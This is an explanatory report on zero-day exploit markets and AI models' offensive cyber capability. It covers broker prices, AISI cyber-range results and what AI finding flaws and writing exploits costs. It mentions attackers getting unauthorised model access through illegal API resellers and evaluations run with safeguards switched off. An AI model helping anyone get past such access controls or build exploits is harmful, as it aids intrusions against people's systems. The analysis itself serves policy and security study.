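# What zero-day exploit markets predict about who will get offensive AI cyber capability

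## Zero-days, exploits and AI models that find them

The zero-day market is a trade in software flaws unknown to the software's maker, and in the tools that exploit them. For about twenty years, governments, specialist brokers and spyware firms have paid researchers for these flaws so they could break into phones and computers, and software makers have paid for them so they could fix them. Few people had the skill to supply the best flaws and exploits, and brokers advertised millions of dollars for them. AI models can now do much of this work. If they can produce what exploit brokers sell, will the same buyers get it?

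An answer has to start with what the brokers sell, because "bug" covers several things that differ greatly in use and price.

### What the trade deals in

A *vulnerability* is a flaw, shared by copies of the same software, that lets someone make the product do what its owner did not allow. An *exploit* is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to gain a result such as control of a device. Phones and browsers have several layers of defense, so an attacker may need an exploit for each, and the full set is an *exploit chain*. For example, a browser handles web pages inside a walled-off area, the sandbox, so an attacker who takes control there still has to get out.

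A software flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the vendor doesn't know about it, and so has had zero days to fix it. People also use the word for an exploit that depends on such a flaw. Once the vendor announces the flaw and releases a patch, it becomes an *n-day*. Everyone can then know about it, and attackers can still use it against any system whose owner hasn't installed the patch. N-days matter more than their low prestige suggests. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers exploited about 29% of them on or before the day they were published, and the rest afterward.

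The same software flaw can be four different goods: a suspected flaw, a flaw the vendor has confirmed, a working exploit, and a full set of tools that gives an attacker months of repeated access without being detected. Pesoli and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions, between a candidate report, an accepted vulnerability, an exploitable vulnerability and an exploit chain.

In their main example, the numbers shrink quickly from one good to the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran Claude Opus 4.6 over nearly 6,000 source files of the Firefox browser and reported 112 suspected flaws to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Several hundred attempts at writing exploits then yielded two crude ones, which worked only in a test setting with security features removed. Firefox's other layers of protection would have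 blunted both, and nobody gained lasting access to anything. Newer models write exploits much better than Opus 4.6 did, but the number of bugs found still measures only the cheapest goods.

Someone who finds a flaw has three main outlets for it. The first is the maker, which often pays a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting the flaw so it can be fixed. Google alone paid out more than $17 million in 2025. The second is an *exploit broker*, a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, usually to governments, which use them for spying and police work. Some governments prefer to buy finished spyware from a *commercial surveillance vendor*, which builds its product on exploits. These customers pay for secrecy, reliability and exclusive use, and advertised prices for a chain of exploits that takes over a phone run to millions of dollars. The third outlet is crime, where a flaw competes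 with cheaper ways of getting in. In Verizon's 2025 breach figures, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of cases and by abusing credentials such as stolen passwords in 22%. Selling a flaw to a broker conflicts with reporting it to the maker, because the broker's customer loses the secret once the maker hears of it.

### What current models can do

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model that Anthropic had just announced. Some of the tests were puzzles in which the model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The harder test used a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to work through alone. One range, The Last Ones,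 simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that skill at attacking computers is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and in working unaided. A firm in the exploit trade has to recruit exploit writers deliberately, whereas a company that builds a good programming assistant gets much of the attack skill along with it.

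By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported results from a later version of Mythos Preview, which also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before. AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is unknown by how much because they solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks.

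So AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it follows many good defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, and the range took five months to build. AISI expected it to go unsolved for some time. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

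| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

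AISI gave the models only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

These results have substantial caveats. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. No human or automated team was responding to the intrusion, the network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and its systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's set-up also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This mistake weakens the result as evidence that models can get in from outside, but much less as evidence of what they can do once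 they have a foothold. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tooling or a bigger budget might have taken the models further.

Brokers sell zero-day exploits for software that millions of people use. The closest public test of whether AI models can produce such exploits comes from Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular gave the model 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used open-source database, and wrote an exploit for it that could run commands on the server. In another challenge, it took control inside a common browser's JavaScript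 engine, the part that runs a web page's code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have had to chain this exploit with another to get out. The model solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated Hard and none of those it rated Elite.

OpenAI assigns its highest risk level, Critical, to a model that can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy supports a Critical rating under the second criterion, as AISI says. The first criterion is closer to what sits at the top of the brokers' price lists, and Irregular's result for GPT-6 Astra does not meet it. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half the time on Zero Energy.

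Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated finding flaws from building exploits. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Progress in finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered those companies up to $100 million of free use, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw.

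Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. If so, ordinary models have been able to find suspected flaws for some time, and the newest models stand out because they are better at writing exploits, which brokers trade.

### An exploit, a permission or a model

Getting offensive AI capability can mean getting an exploit that an AI made, permission to use a capable model, or the model itself. The exploit market is a good guide to who will get AI-made exploits, a middling guide to who will get permission, and a poor guide to who will get the model.

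An exploit made by an AI works and can be sold in the same way as one made by a person. It is useful until the software's maker fixes the flaw, every use risks revealing it, and its owner can sell it to a single buyer who pays for the secret. Agencies that bought exploits from human researchers can buy them from researchers who work with models. Cheaper production may change prices, but nothing about the exploits themselves would lead sellers to new customers.

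A user of an AI model, like a customer of a surveillance vendor in the exploit trade, depends on a seller who chooses its customers and can cut them off. Access varies by customer. OpenAI puts the tightest limits on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Through a *trusted-access programme*, it gives a smaller group of vetted security users a version that refuses less. It also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk.

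Exploit brokers and AI companies have opposite commercial incentives, though. A broker who sold one exploit to everybody would soon have nothing to sell, because somebody would use it carelessly and the maker would patch the flaw. An AI company can serve thousands of users at once and still have the whole model to offer the next day, so it has good commercial reasons to look for as many buyers as possible rather than the one who will pay most for exclusivity. Access depends much more on the company's judgement of the person than on the price, so a government with a large exploit budget has less of an advantage with an AI company than with a broker.

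Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a model. Anyone with the hardware can run such an *open-weight model* without supervision. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A buyer who cannot get into a trusted-access programme can therefore wait for a comparable open-weight model, without having to outbid anyone for it.

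A published model also can't be remedied the way a leaked exploit can. When an exploit becomes public, the software's maker issues a patch, and the exploit loses value as people install it. A published model doesn't depend on a single flaw that someone could repair, and its users can apply it to other software. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US National Academies, accordingly treats limits on access as a way to gain time, but one that is unlikely to last.

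Attackers now using AI in Britain seem to have waited for capable tools to become widely available, or obtained unauthorised access to them, rather than bought from a broker. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses and, as far as the NCSC could tell, did not need zero-days.

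## How brokers and governments price an exploit

In 2007 the security researcher Charlie Miller described trying to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists these figures among about 150 prices from court files, leaks, press reports and brokers' advertisements. AI research agents compiled the list and got some dates wrong, so each price is only as reliable as its source document.

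### What the buyer pays for

The $80,000 offer was for *reach*, meaning the exploit works on the products and versions the buyer's targets use. Buyers of finished spyware pay for reach too. Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, charged €1.2 million to add targets in five more countries, and €3 million for *persistence*, which keeps the spyware on a phone after a restart.

An exploit also costs more if the victim doesn't have to do anything. In March 2025 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for a Telegram exploit that needs one click from the victim and up to $1.5 million for one that needs none, SecurityWeek reported.

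Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, scores exploits out of 100 before it commits to them. According to Zapparoli Manzoni's 2021 talk *Shaping the future 0-day market*, the score covers how widely the exploit works, whether it succeeds more than 80% of the time, how easily the maker could patch the flaw, how long such exploits usually last, and how far Crowdfense trusts the seller. Crowdfense discards anything that scores 30 or less and deploys only what scores above 80. Of every 100 submissions, it tests about 30 and deploys no more than five.

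The few that do are also stealthy. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that an exploit the victim detects is worse than worthless, because it exposes the attacker's methods and may show who the attacker is.

Exclusive rights to an exploit cost extra. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked half a bitcoin, about $30,000, for an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software, or a whole bitcoin to sell it to only one buyer.

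Exploits also need maintenance. An ordinary software update can break one even if the software's maker has never heard of the flaw, so somebody has to test the exploit after each update and repair it if it breaks. Ellis thinks that on the best-defended products, within 12 to 18 months, maintenance costs more than finding the flaw and building the exploit did. In Ellis's illustration, a $7 million exploit chain needs $200,000 of upkeep a month, which adds about a third to its price in the first year.

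Pesoli and colleagues gather these considerations into one relation:

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

The price of an exploit (P) depends on how useful it is to the buyer (U), how scarce it is (S), how exclusive it is and what constraints it has to work under (X), the legal and disclosure risk of the deal (R), and what substitutes the buyer has (A). This relation has no specified formula, so nobody can calculate a price from it. It is useful mainly because it leaves out the cost of production. Cost affects scarcity by limiting how many exploits reach the market, but a buyer with an urgent target may pay far more than an exploit cost to make. If AI models make exploits cheaply, prices will fall only as far as exploits become less scarce or buyers gain substitutes.

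Cheaper substitutes already cap some exploit prices. i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged state customers $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, so a security service that wants one official's email has little reason to pay millions for a phone exploit. Legal risk can raise prices. TechCrunch, as reported by 9to5Mac, suggested that the war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions may have inflated Russian offers because researchers are wary of dealing with a Russian company.

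### What buyers are known to have paid

The best-documented exploit sales are crimes. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the contracts were worth up to $4 million and he received $1.3 million.

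Leaked business documents are the next most reliable source after court records. The main ones are the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor that intruders breached in 2015. Press reports with several sources are also fairly strong evidence. For example, the *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the FBI had paid Azimuth Security, later part of Trenchant, for a way into a locked iPhone.

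| Sale | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight stolen Trenchant components, to Operation Zero, 2022–2025 | $1.3 million received, on contracts worth up to $4 million | Court case |
| iPhone passcode bypass, Azimuth to the FBI, 2016 | $900,000 | Press report |
| Windows exploit, exclusive, to Hacking Team, 2014 | $95,000 (asking price $150,000) | Leaked emails |
| Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive, to Hacking Team, 2014–15 | $80,500 (asking price $100,000) | Leaked emails |
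| Flash exploit, non-exclusive, to Hacking Team, 2013 | $45,000 | Leaked emails |

Governments have disclosed some larger sums, but for finished spyware. Mexico's government says it spent $61 million on 31 contracts for Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli vendor NSO Group. A leaked NSO price list from 2016 lists $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten phones. The total was less than a broker was then offering to pay for a single iPhone exploit chain, because NSO could spread the cost of one chain over many customers.

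The most discreet sellers and the richest agencies are mostly missing from all these records, because a sale becomes public only when somebody leaks, gets caught or chooses to talk. So governments may have secretly paid far more than $900,000 for an exploit.

### What brokers advertise

Zerodium was the first broker to publish a price chart, in November 2015. Two months earlier, it had announced a $1 million prize for taking remote control of an iPhone. Fortune (2015) could not determine whether the competition was genuine or a publicity stunt. Later lists offered much higher prices.

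| Date | Broker | Top offer, iPhone | Top offer, Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |
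| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Advertised prices are ceilings for complete chains, and most submissions earn much less. *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program* (Paganini, 2024) reproduces a list of payouts from $10,000 to $9 million, with the top price for a chain that arrives by text message and needs no click. Crowdfense offered $200,000 for an exploit that takes control inside Chrome's sandbox and $200,000 for one that escapes it, but $2–3 million for a chain that goes on to take over the whole device. The browser exploit that GPT-6 Astra wrote in Irregular's tests, with the sandbox off, would fetch at most $200,000 on this list, even if the browser was Chrome and the exploit was reliable.

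The 2025 price lists are harder to interpret. In March, Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a full exploit chain against Telegram. By August, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, the firm's founder had lowered the $20 million phone offer to $2.5 million. That same month, a new startup advertised $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone, according to a TechCrunch report the compilation cites. The two brokers' offers differed eightfold in the same month, so it is hard to treat either figure as a market price.

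The public figures from 2026 come mostly from criminal forums and are even less reliable. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) reports asking prices of $105,000 for an exploit against the website software WordPress and $200,000 for one against Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Nobody has confirmed that either exploit works or that anyone paid for it.

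The broker Operation Zero agreed in writing to its list price at least once. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams signed a $2 million contract in December 2023, a price consistent with an offer Operation Zero had published in September. This is the one close match in the court papers between an advertised price and a contract. *Confirmed Historical Prices* shows a much wider gap, comparing Operation Zero's $20 million ceiling with an average of about $162,000 for each of Williams's components, a ratio of more than 120. That ratio exaggerates the gap because the $20 million was for a full phone chain, while Williams sold components.

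Williams received about a third of what the contracts promised. The true share may be somewhat higher, since Zero Day notes that the court papers count only upfront payments and don't settle the total. The compilation also states that brokers pay 30–70% of their advertised ceilings, but the sales it lists don't establish this. Hacking Team paid 63% and 81% of asking prices in the two negotiated deals above, but those were sellers' opening prices, not brokers' ceilings.

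An anonymous source in the exploit trade, cited in *Russian zero day seller is offering up to 4 million for Telegram* (2025), doubted that the broker Operation Zero would pay in full. The source expected it to find some standard the exploit failed to meet and pay only part of the price. The source also thought the broker might resell the exploit at two or three times the price, and to several customers.

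### Why the offers rose

The top offer for an iPhone exploit chain rose at least tenfold from Zerodium's first price list to Crowdfense's 2024 list. Brokers mostly attribute the increase to better security from phone and browser makers. When Zerodium tripled its iPhone offer in 2016, it tied its prices to the difficulty of building a full chain, according to an Ars Technica report cited by Apple World Today. Each new layer of defense adds links to the chain, and an update can break any of them. Faster patching also shortens the time a buyer can use the exploit. Fewer people can build a working chain, and each one takes longer to build.

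Demand probably rose too. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* attributes Zerodium's January 2019 price increases to growing demand and harder targets. Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* quotes one specialist who emphasizes governments' desire to read private messages and another who emphasizes how few usable iPhone exploits exist. Operation Zero attributed its 2023 increase to high demand, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*.

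Advertised prices can't separate the two causes because both push prices up, but prices would respond to AI differently in each case. If prices rose because few people could write the exploits, models that write them should bring prices down. If governments want to hack many more phones than they can now, buyers will take up much of the extra supply and prices will fall less. Pesoli and colleagues, who note that prices can fall when one kind of exploit is oversupplied, expect the market to split, with suspected flaws becoming cheap and finished chains keeping a separate, higher price. Operation Zero's price is the only one in the table that fell, but it doesn't test this because it started so far above everyone else's.

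### Buying a secret unseen

A buyer can't inspect a secret flaw without learning it, and then the seller has nothing left to withhold. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) compares the exploit trade to customers who ask suppliers for a rock without saying which one, and who can't examine it until they have paid. The longer a customer hesitates, the more likely the rock is to have lost its value.

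One remedy is for the buyer to promise not to use a flaw if the two sides can't agree on a price. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws for defensive use, makes this promise when it asks researchers to submit a flaw for valuation, according to its *Program Benefits*. The researcher has to trust the buyer to keep its word. Both the Zero Day Initiative and Zerodium, in its 2015 rules, reserved the right to turn down a submission for any reason or none.

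A seller can reveal an exploit in stages. Crowdfense's scoring sheet lists specifications, a video, a meeting and advance delivery of code as forms of proof. According to Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers*, the researcher substantiates the claim, the two sides sign a contract, and Crowdfense tests the code before paying. The broker's customers are paying partly for that testing. Maor Shwartz, who used to run a brokerage, disclosed commissions of 17% from companies and 15% from governments.

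A buyer can test whether an exploit works today but can't tell from that who else has it. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that Williams recognized that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. Neither the seller nor the buyer could therefore count on the other to keep the code secret. A court later ordered Williams to pay $10 million in restitution, according to Zero Day, more than seven times what the Justice Department says the sales brought in.

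AI makes it matter how a flaw was found, which is another thing the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. d'Antoine calls a zero-day a *half-day* if it is in software that AI models search so heavily that someone else will probably find it soon. A flaw that a researcher found by hand in an obscure device looks much like one that a widely available model found in an afternoon, but the second will probably expire sooner. Buyers who can't tell them apart have reason to pay every seller less up front.

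This problem is much smaller when the product is access to a model. A customer can test the model on its own software and decide from the results whether to keep paying, without learning anyone's secret. Customers therefore have much less need for a broker to vouch for quality.

### Instalments, and who loses when a flaw is fixed

Buyers usually protect themselves against an exploit expiring early by paying in installments. Hacking Team paid 50% up front for one Flash exploit, then 25% in each of the next two months. For another, in 2015, it paid 60%, 20% and 20%. Williams's contract of June 2025 used the same proportions, with a first payment of $300,000 and two more of $100,000 each. In another deal, the broker also agreed to pay $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. Shwartz's firm paid part of the price after validating the exploit, which took about 14 days, and the rest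 over three to six months.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $2 million, half on delivery and half in ten monthly payments of $100,000 that stop if the maker fixes the flaw. Let h be the chance of a fix in any month. The seller receives the payment for month k only if the flaw has survived k months, which has probability (1 − h)^k. The expected total is therefore

$1,000,000 + $100,000 × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)¹⁰].

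| Monthly chance of a fix | Chance of receiving all ten payments | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $1.76 million |
| 10% | 35% | $1.59 million |
| 20% | 11% | $1.36 million |
| 30% | 3% | $1.23 million |

The contract price is still $2 million in every row. At a 30% monthly chance, the seller should expect less than a quarter of the deferred million and has a 30% chance of getting none. The buyer also does badly, paying $1 million up front for an exploit that will last, on average, little more than two of the ten months. A buyer who foresees this will want to pay less on delivery and more later, which moves more of the risk to the seller. To keep the old expected income of $1.76 million on the same terms, a seller would have to ask for about $2.87 million. Headline prices could therefore rise while sellers earn no more, making advertised ceilings an even worse guide to payments.

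A 30% monthly chance of losing an exploit is plausible for phones. Zapparoli Manzoni said in a talk that exploits for important classes of phone typically last three to six months, which implies a monthly chance of roughly 17–33%. Crowdfense had a motive to make competitors' exploits look short-lived, because it was contrasting that figure with its own stock, 93% of which had stayed secret for ten months. Still, the estimate dates from before AI models could search code well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is now measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

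Faster expiry should favor firms over people working alone. At a 30% monthly chance of a fix, the deferred part of one contract pays $227,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $253,000. A researcher who spent a year on a single exploit chain bears all of that risk. For a firm with twenty such contracts, the standard deviation of the average payment per contract is only about $57,000, provided the fixes are independent of one another. A firm can also keep staff to repair exploits after updates, which the Williams contracts rewarded with extra payments. If a buyer wants to pay entirely in arrears, a firm can more easily wait for the money.

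The weak point in that argument is the assumption that exploits are lost independently of one another. If a software maker runs a new model over its whole browser and fixes hundreds of flaws in a month, a firm that specializes in that browser could lose most of its stock at once. Firms will be safest if they spread their work across many products, which takes more people or more automation.

Both d'Antoine and Zapparoli Manzoni expect lone researchers to become less common. Zapparoli Manzoni already said this in 2021, arguing that phones and browsers had become too hard for one person, so AI can't be the original cause. Both run or represent businesses that gain if researchers join organized groups. A serious counterargument is that AI could make exploits cheaper to produce, letting one researcher hold ten instead of one and spread the risk alone. That works only if the researcher can also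 find buyers and maintain all ten.

Faster expiry favors buyers that can use an exploit as soon as it arrives. If an agency needs three months to approve an operation and prepare its tools, a typical half-day will expire before the operation starts. d'Antoine expects offensive customers to decide about risk much earlier in an exploit's life. Criminal buyers may already be quick enough. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE of underground advertisements from January to October 2026. Some deals closed in under six hours, though the researchers had no independent proof that the exploits did what the sellers claimed.

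## What AI does to the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

In August 2026 the security firm XBOW built a set of exploits that broke out of Google's Chrome browser when the user loaded a web page. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW ran up about $40,000 in AI charges over six days. The $250,000 is the reward Google paid for the exploits, not what a spy agency would have offered. Crowdfense's 2024 price list offered $2–3 million for a similar but more demanding product, a Chrome chain that takes over the whole device.

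AI directly affects the cost of making an exploit, but it affects the price only to the extent that it makes exploits less scarce. So it matters which costs have fallen.

### The cost chain

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search for flaws into five kinds of work.

| Cost | Work it pays for |
|---|---|
| G | Generating candidate reports, mostly model charges |
| V | Validating the reports: reproducing each flaw and removing duplicates |
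| I | Proving impact, for example by writing an exploit |
| F | Preparing a repair package with tests, a patch and an explanation |
| T | Triage by the software's maintainers, who rank, review and ship the fix |

The total bill is G + V + I + F + T, but a total is hard to interpret without knowing what it bought. Suppose a search produces N candidate reports, and a share s of them turn out to be real vulnerabilities. Then

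cost per confirmed vulnerability = (G + V) / (N × s).

If the searcher wants vulnerabilities that an attacker could actually use, the cost of proving impact goes on top, and only the exploitable share, e, counts as success:

cost per exploitable vulnerability = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e).

For a fix that the maintainers accept, the cost is (G + V + F + T) / (N × s).

The formulas describe defenders' costs. An attacker can skip the repair package and the triage, but has to pay for reliability, stealth and upkeep, which the formulas leave out. A model that halves G, V and I therefore doesn't halve the cost of the exploits that brokers sell.

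### Finding flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox

The best-known cost figure comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). About a thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. Taking "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, Pesoli and colleagues calculate an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding.

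The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The expected cost of finding a particular flaw is the average cost of a run divided by the chance that a run finds it. The OpenBSD runs averaged less than $20 each, so if only one run in a thousand would find that flaw, the expected cost of finding it is under $20,000. The several dozen other findings come at no extra cost.

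The $417–833 range covers only model charges, not the security professionals Anthropic hired to check reports by hand, and any duplicates or trivial bugs among the findings would raise the cost of each useful one. The most serious OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it, so it doesn't provide the kind of access for which brokers pay the most. In a similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000, and the flaw that Carlini and colleagues chose to describe would be hard to turn into an exploit.

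The Firefox work gives a better idea of s, the share of reports that matter. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 112 reports, 22 were vulnerabilities, or 19.6%. Carlini and colleagues state that all 112 reports described real bugs. Similarly, Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from Claude, 22 of them security flaws. So about four-fifths of the reports were genuine defects that didn't count as vulnerabilities, rather than mistakes by the model. Someone still had to review about five reports to find each vulnerability and about eight to find each high-severity one.

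Mozilla did part of that sorting. Anthropic at first validated each flaw itself, but Mozilla then encouraged it to submit everything in bulk, which moved much of V from the searcher's budget to the software maker's.

Anthropic hasn't published what it cost to run the model for the Firefox search. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the sake of argument. They estimate that validating each report takes an expert half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. Adding their two estimates gives the following range.

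| Firefox search, illustrative | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges (G) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Validation of 112 reports (V) | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Total | $10,600 | $76,000 |
| Per confirmed vulnerability (22) | $482 | $3,455 |
| Per high-severity vulnerability (14) | $757 | $5,429 |

On these assumptions, a free model would cut the total cost by 47% in the low case and 26% in the high case. If the model cost $5,000 and validation cost $56,000, making the model free would save only 8%. Once people's time makes up most of the total, further savings have to come from automating validation rather than from cheaper models.

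Software tools can already check automatically whether a bug in how a program handles memory is real, and Anthropic's researchers mostly looked for these bugs. No equally reliable tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. Models may also be able to judge severity. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. If that holds up elsewhere, a searcher could send only the worst flaws for human review and reduce V considerably.

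### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The two crude exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote for Firefox cost about $4,000 in model charges, or $2,000 each, including failed attempts. That figure excludes the cost of finding the flaws and of escaping the sandbox, since the test setup had no sandbox. It is closer to the price of one component that has not yet been made reliable than to the price of an exploit chain.

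Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. At that ratio, finding a Firefox vulnerability would cost around $200 in model charges, near the bottom of the range that Pesoli and colleagues assumed.

Then the gap narrowed quickly. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, again in a test setup with no sandbox, and it wrote 181 working exploits where Opus 4.6 had written two. They don't give the cost, but even if they had spent ten times as much as in the first experiment, each exploit would have cost about $220.

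The same researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Two exploits that the researchers chose to describe cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took a day or less. Including failed attempts would less than double these costs, since more than half the attempts succeeded, provided a failure cost about as much as a success. Both exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it, and both depend on a setting that most well-secured machines disable.

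The model failed at a harder and more valuable task. It found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them because of the system's other defenses, so there is no cost per exploit to report. On FreeBSD, which is less heavily defended, Mythos Preview found a remote flaw and wrote a complete exploit for it in several hours.

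Reliability matters a lot in exploits for sale because the buyer may get only one attempt. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The testers gave each model the flaw and its patch, and Mythos Preview took full control of the engine's process in 21 cases. For one flaw, public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. This is a single case, but it suggests that models can supply some of the quality that the five-part cost chain leaves out.

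### Starting from a flaw someone already knows

Some of the lowest prices come from security vendors that began with known flaws. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the company, which sells AI security testing, had seven public models look for one critical flaw in V8 that wasn't in their training data. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

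The tenfold fall in two months was in the cost of refinding one flaw that Xint knew was there. Pesoli and colleagues argue that refinding a known flaw doesn't measure discovery, because whoever sets the test has already narrowed the search. Searching a thousand similar pieces of code at $4.24 each would cost $4,240 before checking any false alarms, and there might be nothing to find.

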